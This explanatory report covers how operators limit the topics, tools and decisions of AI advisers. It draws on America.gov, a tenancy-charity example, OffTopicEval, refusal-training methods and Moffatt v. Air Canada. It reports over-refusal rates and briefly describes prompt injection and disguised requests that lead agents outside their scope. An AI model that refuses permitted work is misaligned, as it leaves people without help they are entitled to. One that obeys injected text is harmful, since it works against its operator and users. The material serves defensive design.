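# Limiting the topics, information, tools and decisions of AI agents that advise, mediate or triage

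## How an AI adviser is built and where it can be limited

An AI adviser is software that uses a large language model to answer people's questions or to help sort and settle their cases. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to write replies to text, and it can converse about almost any subject. The organisation that deploys the adviser is its operator, which is usually separate from the developer that trained the model and from the user who types the questions. Few operators want everything the model can do, so they set the system's scope, which is the set of requests, information sources, actions and decisions that they permit.

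The US government's portal America.gov, which opened on 29 September 2026, is one example. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and answers questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, according to *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (The News International, 2026). It is advertised as giving answers "only from official government sources" (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). It can explain what an application requires but cannot submit one, though *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027. A day after the launch, the chatbot also began to decline some political questions. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it had answered a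 question about fraud in the 2020 election on the first day by citing official federal assessments, but replied the next day that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections".

### Advice, mediation and triage

Advice tells a person what the facts or rules mean for them, or what to do. Individualized advice is a diagnosis, recommendation or plan fitted to one person's circumstances, as opposed to general information. A claimant who asks whether a part-time job will reduce her housing support wants individualized advice. Mediation helps people in a dispute reach their own settlement, as when an agent carries offers between a landlord and a tenant who disagree about a deposit. Triage sorts cases by urgency or destination. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a triage experiment in which 1,298 adults in the UK each read a medical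 scenario and chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some of them had help from a chatbot running on a 2024 model.

These tasks are high-stakes partly because the user cannot easily check the answer. Someone who knew enough to check it would have less need to ask. In May 2026 *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* tested five public chatbots on patients' questions about vascular disease and surgery. Of the 110 answers, 107 received the top score for agreement with medical guidelines. The paper still listed "limited visible verifiability" among the barriers to use by patients, along with poor readability and incomplete reasoning about the individual case.

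An error can also lose someone a benefit, leave them with a bad settlement, or mean that nobody calls an ambulance. A human doing the same work would often owe a professional duty to the person they were helping. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform that is meant to answer questions about configuring the software. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, answering could breach regulation or professional norms even if the answer is technically correct.

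European Union law treats several of these uses as high-risk. The AI Act's *Annex III* includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, systems for triaging emergency patients, and systems that help apply the law to the facts in alternative dispute resolution. Legislators have postponed the rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

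### The path of one message

A language model only produces text. Weber (2026) explains in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that the software around the model turns this text into action. The model writes a call to a tool, which is an outside function such as reading a record or booking an appointment. The surrounding software, which holds the passwords and the working code, carries out the call and can return the result to the model. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly describes an agent as a model with tools and instructions, but reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs a task through several steps. Weber uses the word for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. This broader definition suits a discussion of limits better, because a chatbot that only answers questions also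 needs a defined scope.

Suppose a woman who receives housing support writes to a benefits office's agent. Her employer has cut her hours. She asks whether her payment will change and asks the agent to update her claim.

Her message first goes through an input check. Some checks are plain rules, such as a maximum length or a list of blocked terms. Others use a guard model, a separate model or classifier that checks messages going into or out of the agent and can block or revise them. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes one at an archive of protein structures. A short call to a language model labels each message as on-topic or off-topic, lets through greetings and questions about depositing structures, and declines sales pitches and job applications. At about this point, some operators also sort messages by what the user wants and choose a way of responding to each type. Government Digital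 Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the British government does this in GOV.UK Chat.

The software next assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model will read. The prompt begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. The earlier conversation comes next, then the new question.

The model may have learned outdated rules on housing support, or none, so the software adds the current ones by retrieval. It finds passages in a chosen collection and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. In the common design, Weber explains, the software has already cut the documents into short chunks and converted each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that lets a computer measure how close two texts are in meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and pastes the closest chunks into the prompt, so the model plays no part in the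 selection. In newer "agentic" designs, the model itself runs the searches, for instance over websites or databases, and the operator then has to control the search tools as well as the collection.

The agent needs tools to look up the woman's record and to change it. OpenAI distinguishes tools that fetch data from tools that act, and advises operators to rate each tool's risk by whether it can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it requires and how much money is at stake. Software can run checks both before and after a tool call. *EffGen* (2026) documents a framework that checks each tool's policy before a call to determine whether to allow it, deny it or hold it for approval. After the call, the framework strips personal details from the result before the model reads it. The benefits office might allow its agent to read the record but hold any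 change for a caseworker's approval. In the design described in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a held call pauses the whole run. The software can store the unfinished run, which resumes once someone has approved or rejected the action.

An output check then examines the draft reply and can pass, redact or suppress it. The woman receives her answer, or the agent makes a hand-off, passing the conversation or case to a person or another service. OpenAI's guide names two usual triggers for bringing in a person, which are repeated failure (for example, to understand the request) and actions that are sensitive, irreversible or otherwise high-stakes.

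### Inputs, channels, topics and decisions

The operator can set a limit at every point on this path. Input limits determine which documents, record fields and messages the agent may read. These limits are often less strict than they appear. For example, America.gov answers from official sources, but it also lets users upload PDFs they have received from the federal government, and the operator has not read those files in advance.

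Limits on channels govern whom and what the agent may reach, and in what form. An operator might let the agent write to the user but not to the user's landlord, or let it send a caseworker a form with fixed fields but no free text. Limits on topics govern what the agent may discuss. The benefits office may want its agent to explain housing support but not discuss immigration law. A limit on inputs cannot fully replace this limit on topics, because the underlying model probably learned a good deal about immigration law in training and would retain it even if the office removed the immigration documents from the collection.

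Limits on decisions restrict an agent's decision authority, which is its power to make something take effect without another person's approval. An agent may have a tool for updating claims but lack the authority to update one if a caseworker must approve every change. Weber's survey of commercial products suggests that this authority is growing. Systems that vendors call copilots mostly ask the user to confirm each step, while those with the newer label "agent" tend to plan and carry out several steps and show the user only the outcome. Some operators delegate only a little authority. A pilot in Utah, for example, delegates one narrow decision about prescriptions.

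Informing and deciding are harder to separate than the definitions imply. Under European Commission guidance, a system is high-risk if it evaluates whether a person is eligible for a preventive health screening. A system that only identifies people in need of preventive care is not in that category, unless someone uses its output to prioritise or exclude people or otherwise influence their access. A triage agent that ranks cases for human review may have no formal authority to decide, but if the reviewers never reach the bottom of the list, its ranking in effect decides the cases they don't review.

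### Asked-for and enforced limits

An operator can impose many of these restrictions in two ways. The first is an asked-for limit, which is an instruction in the system prompt, for example that the agent must not change a claim without approval. It depends on the model following the instruction. The second is an enforced limit, where the operator builds the surrounding software so that no change goes through without approval, whatever the model produces.

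Limits set only by instructing the model are weak because the model has to work out which parts of its input to obey. The operator's instructions, the user's message and the retrieved documents all reach it as text. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text in a message or document as an instruction. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* calls prompt injection a common and dangerous form of attack. A user with no hostile purpose can also lead an agent out of its scope by asking for something in an unexpected way.

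Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models keep to limits of this kind. They built 21 agents, each with a system prompt listing what it should and should not handle, and asked them general-knowledge questions unrelated to their jobs. GPT-5 refused 98% of these questions when they were asked plainly, and 63% when the researchers disguised them as in-scope requests. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% in both conditions. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figures do not measure how current models behave. But the gap between the two shows that how well a limit set by a system prompt holds depends on the model. An operator that relies on such a limit may have to test it again whenever the operator changes models.

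Withholding a tool does not depend on such habits. If the benefits office never connects its agent to the payments system, no message can make the agent issue a payment unless another tool gives it access. Topic limits are harder to enforce this way because operators cannot simply remove a subject from a model. They therefore put a guard model around the agent. Software enforces the block, but a model or classifier decides when to trigger it and can be wrong. The evidence for guard models is encouraging but thin. In a preliminary test on an agent that finds geographic data, *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (2026) found that security rules in the system prompt worked better than no rules, and that a separate guard intercepted every attack in the test.

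Where and when a check runs also affects what it can stop. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. An agent in the middle can call a tool without either check running, so OpenAI advises operators to put a check next to any tool that has an effect in the world. The toolkit can also save time by running an input check in parallel with the main agent, but the agent may then start work before the check finishes. An operator that cannot accept this has to make the agent wait.

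The two ways of setting a limit look alike from outside. America.gov stopped discussing the 2020 election but continued to contradict President Trump's claim about record inflation. Either a new line in the system prompt or a guard model with a narrow list of subjects could produce that pattern. Reporters could not establish whether the administration had changed the settings at all.

### Three recurring errors

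An agent can fail by answering an out-of-scope request, which is one the operator wants it to decline or pass on, whether or not answering would do harm. It can also fail by declining an in-scope request, which is called over-refusal. Efforts to reduce one failure often increase the other. Among the smaller models that Lei and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 99.9% of in-scope questions but refused only 8% of the plainly out-of-scope ones. GPT-4o mini refused 98% of the out-of-scope questions but also about 35% of the in-scope ones.

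To compare such models, Lei and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for in-scope questions, A, and the average refusal rate for plain and disguised out-of-scope questions, R, which is 2AR / (A + R). An agent that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that answers everything. GPT-4o mini scores 77 out of 100 and Claude 3.5 Haiku scores 60. The formula gives equal weight to refusing in-scope questions and answering out-of-scope ones, but few operators would consider these errors equally serious. A museum can tolerate a guide that chats about football, but for a clinic, an intake agent that recommends a drug dose is a much bigger problem than one that refuses questions about parking.

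What counts as either error also depends on the scope the operator sets. America.gov's refusal to repeat official findings on election fraud was an over-refusal if the government regards those findings as federal information. If it regards them as political commentary, the refusal was correct and the answer given on the first day was a mistake.

The remaining error is a hand-off that the agent misses or makes needlessly. A health agent misses one when it keeps answering general questions after the user has mentioned chest pain. A benefits agent makes a needless one when it sends a question about opening hours to a caseworker, which lengthens the queue for people who need one. Counts of acceptances and refusals do not capture this error, because an agent that declines to discuss chest pain but does not hand the user off would still get full marks for refusing.

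## How operators decide what the agent may do

The operator has to write down what the agent is for before anyone can count over-refusals or missed hand-offs. That text usually goes into the system prompt. The people who configure the guard model, write the tests and review transcripts also need it, and must interpret it the same way.

Lei and colleagues gave each test agent a written scope that set out its role, the requests to handle, the requests to refuse, a fallback reply for anything out of scope, and examples of good answers and good refusals. Permitted requests included those for step-by-step instructions and referrals to official support channels, while forbidden ones included requests to reveal sensitive data, process transactions or impersonate staff. Each scope also had rules for resisting prompt injection.

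### A tenancy adviser

Suppose a housing charity in England wants an agent for private tenants. The first draft of its system prompt reads, "Help tenants with questions about renting. Do not give legal advice." A tenant writes that she paid a deposit seven weeks ago and her landlord has not protected it. She asks whether she can stop paying rent until he does.

English law gives a landlord 30 days to protect a deposit in an approved scheme. An agent that tells a tenant this is only stating the law. If it adds that the seven weeks her landlord has taken is over the limit, it is applying the law to her facts. Some lawyers would call that advice, although it only requires comparing two periods of time. Telling her to withhold the rent is plainly advice, and she could lose her home if she follows it.

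The charity does better to list specific acts than to write "no legal advice", which does not settle where in that sequence the agent should stop. One model might refuse even to mention the 30-day rule, while another might write "this is not legal advice" and then tell her to stop paying. The same ambiguity would affect the charity's reviewers when they read the transcripts, and a guard model that had to label each reply as legal advice or not.

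| Part of the scope | What the charity writes |
|---|---|
| Role | Explain the charity's published guides to private tenants in England and prepare them to speak to a housing adviser. |
| Permitted | State a rule from a guide and link to it. Work out a deadline from a date the tenant gives. List documents to gather. Fill in the charity's standard deposit letter. Offer an appointment. |
| Forbidden | Predict who would win a dispute. Recommend withholding rent, signing, moving out or going to court. Interpret a clause in the tenant's own agreement. Contact the landlord. |
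| Fallback reply | "I can't help you decide that. A housing adviser can, and I can book you an appointment." |
| Borderline examples | "Is my landlord late?" Permitted: give the deadline and point out that it has passed. "Is it worth taking him to court?" Forbidden: use the fallback reply. |

Under this version, the agent tells the tenant about the 30-day rule, works out when the landlord's deadline passed, offers her the letter and passes the question about rent to an adviser. Two reviewers using the list should mostly agree on whether it did these things. The charity can also move some of the list from the prompt into software. Ordinary code can calculate the deadline, the letter can have fixed fields, and an agent with no email tool cannot email the landlord.

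The list also has drawbacks. Tenants will ask for harmless things that nobody foresaw, such as a guide in Polish, and the agent will refuse them until somebody amends the list. The agent must also still use judgement in choosing which rule to state, and a correct rule that does not apply to the tenant's type of tenancy can mislead her as badly as a wrong one.

Borderline examples matter most here. Lei and colleagues kept only the in-scope test questions that all three annotators placed in scope. This makes for a clean benchmark, but an operator should keep the questions on which its staff disagree, because those show where the wording is vague. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases.

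### Rules from outside

In England anyone may give general legal advice about a tenancy, so the charity's limits on its agent are largely its own choice. Operators in other fields have less freedom.

In August 2025, Illinois passed one of the strictest laws on AI in therapy, and it took effect immediately. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy in the state, including therapy offered through AI. They may not let an AI system "make independent therapeutic decisions", "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication", detect clients' emotions, or produce treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and drafting general messages, and for keeping notes under certain conditions. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000. The drafters used the tenancy adviser's method of naming both the permitted and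 the forbidden acts, rather than only forbidding "therapy by AI". The hard cases involve the exemptions, which cover self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. An agent that teaches a breathing exercise probably qualifies, but one that asks the user every evening how the exercise went is harder to classify.

Later state laws on chatbots mostly aim to reduce emotional harms to users, such as dependence and self-harm, but many also limit what a chatbot may claim to be. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts almost 100 chatbot bills and 16 states that had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July 2026. A common provision restricts chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed medical professionals. California's AB 489 has a similar aim, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice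 from AI*. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company behind Character.AI over a chatbot named "Emilie" that had presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Bills in Congress would set similar rules nationwide, but none had become law as of August.

An operator can comply with a rule against impersonation by changing how the agent describes itself, but in Illinois an agent that conducts therapy breaks the law however it describes itself. Besides Illinois, Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* lists California, Nevada and Utah as restricting or prohibiting unlicensed mental health services. It advises companies to consider marketing and users' experience, as well as the agent's outputs, when they assess whether an agent seems to provide a professional service. JCOTS notes that many of the state bills exempt customer service chatbots, which could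 cover many of the advisers that companies run. A state can also relax its licensing rules for a trial, as Utah has done for prescription renewals.

Developers add contractual rules. OpenAI's usage policy of 29 October 2025 forbids customers from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some news outlets wrongly reported this as a ban on medical and legal answers in ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, and its earlier policy had already contained a similar restriction. The rule governs what people may do with the service, so a clinic that deploys an agent to recommend treatments has to involve a clinician, while a member of the public can still ask ChatGPT about a rash. The policy does not define appropriate involvement. A doctor who reads every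 reply before it is sent would presumably be enough, but it is unclear whether a doctor who samples one conversation in a hundred would be.

UK financial regulation distinguishes guidance from advice. A firm authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority gives regulated investment advice when it makes a personal recommendation, meaning that it recommends a particular investment and either presents it as suitable for the customer or bases the recommendation on the customer's circumstances. The firm's agent can explain what an index fund is, but if it asks about a customer's savings and then names a fund for her to buy, the firm has given advice. Organisations without authorisation are more restricted, because even an impersonal view on the merits of a particular investment can count as regulated advice. The regulator also created a middle category, targeted support, with a start date of April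 2026. It allows firms with the right permission to suggest a product or a course of action to a group of customers who share certain characteristics. A firm whose agent tells a customer what "people in your position" should consider may therefore need that permission.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose. It lists emergency triage as high-risk, whether or not the system gives anything that a lawyer or doctor would call advice. The rules for high-risk systems on that list, postponed until December 2027, will not prohibit triage agents, but they will require providers to manage risks, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Operators will have to assign competent staff to that oversight. Other law, including the rules on medical devices, applies in the meantime.

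These rules variously depend on who holds a licence, how personal the answer is, what the agent calls itself and what the system is for. An operator therefore has to work out separately, for each rule that applies to it, which acts to permit or forbid.

### What developers let operators change

The scope an operator sets also has to fit within the rules the developer has trained into the model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let operators narrow a model's scope a great deal. For example, a bank can confine a general-purpose model to questions about the bank's own mortgages.

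Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to follow even unusual restrictions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, stated or not. But operators may not turn the model against its users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users "what it can't help with", even if it can't say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It should point them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not deceive them into thinking they are talking to a human, manipulate them against their own interests, or help with illegal acts against them, such as unlawful data collection.

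This affects how an operator writes its fallback reply. The tenancy adviser's reply is acceptable because it tells the tenant that she has to ask somebody else. If the agent falsely replied "Sorry, I didn't understand that", it would stay within its topics just as well, but the tenant might rephrase her question several times before giving up.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which calls operators "developers", in October 2026. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI calls the firmest rules "root-level",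 and they can come only from the Spec itself. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the previous edition and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged, though the explanation of root-level rules now puts more weight on preventing the exposure of private information and violations of the law.

Two of the smaller changes matter to operators. The Spec now prohibits the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly, which affects any agent that can call other agents. OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling and reporting side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. An operator that relies on its agent to report everything it has changed should require this in its own instructions, which rank above the user's.

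Under the new Spec, the model should also work out what people want instead of following their instructions to the letter. This may make up for some badly written scopes. A model that can infer why a charity fears giving legal advice may stop at a sensible point without being told where. But the charity is then relying on the model's interpretation of its motives to set the boundary, and a replacement model may interpret them differently.

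Developers train models to provide these protections, but nothing enforces them. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. If an operator needs an emergency number to appear whenever a user mentions chest pain, it should have software add the number.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Training and contracts don't settle who pays when an agent gets something wrong. The best-known answer comes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim over an air fare that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in writing, without a hearing.

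Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and that a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

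Moffatt bought a ticket out for $794.98 and, a few days later, a ticket back for $845.38. An employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline did not pay the refund.

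Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

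The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers answered that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site over another, or to check one against the other. Finally, Air Canada relied on its contract terms, but it never submitted them, so it had not proved that defence. Rivers found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

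The precedent is well known but narrow. It is a small-claims decision against a company that was represented by an employee and did not submit its main document. A company that properly submitted a clear contractual exclusion as evidence might have done better. The decision also does not mention any warning that the chatbot could be wrong, so it does not settle whether such a warning would limit liability.

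Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about that airline's fares, which it was there to discuss, so even a perfect topic limit would have let the question through. Lei and colleagues nevertheless cite the case as the kind of liability that an agent risks when it strays outside its scope. Limits on what the chatbot could do with the question would have been more useful. The airline could have made it quote the policy page word for word, or forbidden it to state refund conditions at all.

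### Can a disclaimer do the work of a limit?

Many operators put a line under the chat window warning that the AI can make mistakes. The warning is easy to add and seems to move some of the responsibility to the user. But it does not limit what the agent can do, so any protection it gives depends on users becoming more careful.

The evidence that general warnings protect users from an AI advisor's errors is poor. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), which reviewed the experiments in June, distinguishes between whether users doubt an answer, whether they check it and whether they act on it. It found that, of the measures an organisation can easily adopt, general warnings had "the weakest and most mixed effects". In one randomised trial, medical students worked on diagnoses with ChatGPT, and some of them saw the standard notice that it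 can make mistakes. The notice made no significant difference to how far they followed its advice. In another experiment, telling people in advance that AI is an unreliable source made them more sceptical of AI in general, but it barely changed how much the false claims they then read influenced them.

An experiment with 400 people comes closest to a direct comparison. Participants answered logic questions and made numerical estimates with a language model's help, and the researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left the reader to work out the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions. In general, none made people better at telling good advice from bad, so a warning might make a tenant distrust a correct deadline as much as an incorrect one. In some conditions, participants also grew more confident after relying on the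 model badly.

Few of these studies observed real customers or claimants using an organisation's own adviser. Most recorded only what people finally did, so it is hard to know whether a warning failed because users ignored it or because they tried to check and could not. Users might take more care over their own rent than over a quiz, but they might also take less, because an official logo encourages trust and the organisation that posts the warning often advertises the agent as reliable.

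Operators cannot count on the model to include a warning. Medical disclaimers appeared in an average of 26% of AI responses in 2022 and in under 1% in 2025, according to the Petrie-Flom Center.

More specific information works better. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment across three kinds of task in which people caught more errors after reading where the system tended to fail. This suggests that telling users the tenancy adviser often gets joint tenancies wrong would help them more than telling them it can make mistakes. Citing sources also helps, apparently because it makes checking easier, while explanations without sources made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. But a source doesn't help users who have no reason to open it. The reply that misled Moffatt, for example, linked to the correct rule.

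## Keeping the conversation to permitted topics

A written scope has no effect unless the system can recognise requests that fall outside it. The tenancy adviser has to tell from a tenant's wording whether the tenant wants to know a deadline or who would win in court. Chatbot designers worked on this problem before large language models, and some of what they learned still applies.

### Intent classifiers

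Older chatbots could do only what their designers had listed. An intent classifier assigned each message to one of a fixed set of purposes, such as checking a balance or requesting leave, and the software then ran the steps written for that purpose. Such a chatbot could not discuss immigration law because its designers had written no responses about it. But if the classifier had no category for other topics, it assigned every message to a listed purpose, so a customer who asked about football might receive an account balance.

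Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, measured how well classifiers avoided this mistake. They paid crowd workers to write 22,500 short queries covering 150 intents, and collected another 1,200 that matched none of them. They tried several ways of catching the out-of-scope queries, including adding "out of scope" as a 151st intent with its own training examples, and rejecting any message whose best match had a low probability. BERT, a leading language model of the time, picked the right intent for about 97% of in-scope queries, but caught only 40% of out-of-scope queries with the extra intent and 52% with the probability cut-off. The best system they tested caught 66%, after training on 250 out-of-scope examples instead of 100. Such examples were expensive because almost a third of the queries workers wrote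 to be out of scope turned out to be in scope.

Out-of-scope requests are hardest to catch when they resemble permitted ones. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, reported this from an IBM platform that more than 10,000 customers used to build virtual assistants. They also showed how a probability cut-off can cause needless hand-offs. A customer who asks to speak to an agent about a retirement account matches two intents, "agent" and "retirement account". The classifier splits its probability between them, and if neither share reaches the cut-off, the system treats a valid request as out of scope. To address this, they reduced the classifier's confidence according to a message's distance from the nearest known example. Across the test datasets, this raised the share of out-of-scope requests caught from 65% to 79%, with no loss of accuracy on in-scope ones.

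GOV.UK Chat's question router is a modern tool similar to these classifiers. But unlike the old chatbots, a large language model will generate an answer to almost any question unless something prevents it.

### Methods for making a language model refuse

The easiest method is to set the limit in the system prompt, which the operator can change in minutes without any training data. Because the limit is an instruction, it is only as reliable as the model is at following instructions.

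A guard model judges messages separately, often using the operator's rules. If it flags a message, the software can substitute the fallback reply or ask for a revision, as in g-AMIE, a Google system that takes medical histories. The protein archive's help desk runs its check before retrieval to avoid wasting computing power on sales pitches. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* also describes a second layer for messages that pass the check. The system prompt instructs the main model to say when the retrieved passages do not answer the question and to direct the user to the support team.

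An operator can fine-tune a model to refuse requests outside its permitted topics. The operator collects in-scope requests paired with good answers and out-of-scope requests paired with a standard refusal. Training on these examples adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those replies more probable.

Preference training pairs each request with an answer and a refusal, and marks the answer as better if the request is in scope and the refusal as better if it is not. A common version, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other, with a penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour. Unlike plain fine-tuning, which shows the model only replies to imitate, preference training also shows it which refusals are wrong.

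A probe is a small classifier trained to detect whether a request is in scope from the model's internal states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes the request. Using a probe doesn't change the model. It does require access to the internal states, which an operator normally lacks if it reaches the model only through a developer's online service.

Circuit breakers, which researchers first developed to stop dangerous answers, use the internal states as a target for training. Let r₀(x) be the states of the original model on request x, at certain chosen layers, and r₁(x) the states of the model in training. For a permitted request xₐ, the training penalises any change:

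Lₐ = ‖r₀(xₐ) − r₁(xₐ)‖²

This is the squared distance between the old and new states. For a request xᵣ that the model should refuse, the training penalises similarity:

Lᵣ = max(0, cos(r₀(xᵣ), r₁(xᵣ)))

The cosine is 1 when the old and new states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training minimises a weighted sum, L = α(t)Lₐ + β(t)Lᵣ, whose weights change during training. The model should then handle permitted requests as before, while its processing of other requests no longer resembles the processing that led to an answer. It often responds to those requests by repeating the same fragment of text, so the operator also needs software that detects this output and replaces it with the fallback reply.

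### A comparison from 2024

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared all of these methods except separate guard models. They used small open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current ones. Their requests came mainly from a public collection of language tasks, and they usually trained on 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to reject.

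An adviser normally has several jobs, so the test with several permitted tasks is the most relevant. In one version, the model was allowed to do six kinds of task, including summarising, writing stories and judging the sentiment of reviews. In training, the examples of requests to refuse were all maths problems or requests to work out the result of a described function. The researchers tested the model on new requests of those two kinds, and on kinds of out-of-scope request that were not in the training data.

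| Method | Permitted requests refused | Familiar out-of-scope requests refused | Unfamiliar out-of-scope requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The probe caught the most unfamiliar requests, but it also refused almost a fifth of the permitted ones. With circuit breakers, the model refused as many permitted requests as it did with the system prompt alone. This is to be expected, because a method designed to preserve how the model handles permitted requests also preserves its mistaken refusals.

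Fine-tuning did well on familiar requests but worse than a system prompt alone on unfamiliar ones. A model that has seen refusals only for maths and program execution could learn to refuse whatever resembles those two, or to refuse anything outside its six tasks. Both rules fit the training examples perfectly, so the model cannot infer from them which one the operator meant. Each additional kind of refused request makes the narrow rule harder to fit to the examples.

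Yunis and colleagues also reversed the roles, permitting maths and programming and taking the refusal examples from the six other kinds of task. The fine-tuned model then refused 52% of unfamiliar requests instead of 28%. Because the permitted tasks had also changed, this comparison does not isolate the effect of more varied refusal examples. In separate experiments, they added kinds of refused request while keeping the permitted task and the total number of examples fixed. Circuit breakers did relatively better with few kinds, and fine-tuning improved greatly with more. The number of examples mattered less, and most methods worked well with as few as 128.

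The charity should therefore collect a few refusals on each of many subjects before it collects hundreds about immigration law. It also needs examples of requests just outside the permitted topics, such as a request to predict the outcome of a deposit dispute. Yunis and colleagues found that all the trained methods could restrict a model to summarising news, and make it refuse to summarise anything else, when the refusal examples included other kinds of summary.

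They recommended starting with fine-tuning or a probe when varied examples are available, partly because circuit breakers were difficult to tune. A small change in the number of training steps could greatly change the results. Circuit breakers generally held up better than fine-tuning against disguised requests, but no method came close to stopping all of them.

A more recent method, from Shaheen and Mendelson's *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), tries to do without refusal examples. It breaks a model's internal states into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and records which features tend to follow which from layer to layer when the model reads in-scope text. It then flags requests that produce unusual sequences. The method was much worse at detecting near misses than text on quite different subjects. On the 150-intent dataset from Larson and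 colleagues, its performance with the smaller of two models fell sharply, which Shaheen and Mendelson attribute to many narrow intents sharing the same features. Examples of permitted requests alone may therefore be enough to exclude questions about football but not to separate one kind of tenancy question from another.

Another approach, activation steering, pushes a model's internal states towards refusal as it runs. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that this cleanly separated in-scope from out-of-scope questions inside several models that read both images and text. Lei and colleagues tried a version on three small models, using each as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. The combined score for accepting and refusing correctly rose by 3 to 17 points, but they had to search for the best layer and steering strength separately for each model and agent.

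### Guard models that read the operator's rules

The first widely used guard models checked for fixed categories of harm, such as violence or sexual content. These categories do not cover promising a refund that the company does not offer. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model that takes the operator's rules as part of its input. The rules can be as ordinary as "Do not discuss religion" or a 60-day limit on returns.

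The training data for DynaGuard started with about 500 handwritten rules. Language models expanded these to 5,000, which were combined into 40,000 different policies. Other models wrote conversations in which an agent kept or broke a policy. A model labeled each conversation by checking it against one rule at a time, which models do more reliably than checking a long list. DynaGuard then learned the harder task of deciding whether a conversation broke any rule in the whole policy. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 carefully made conversations and uses rules that do not appear in the training data.

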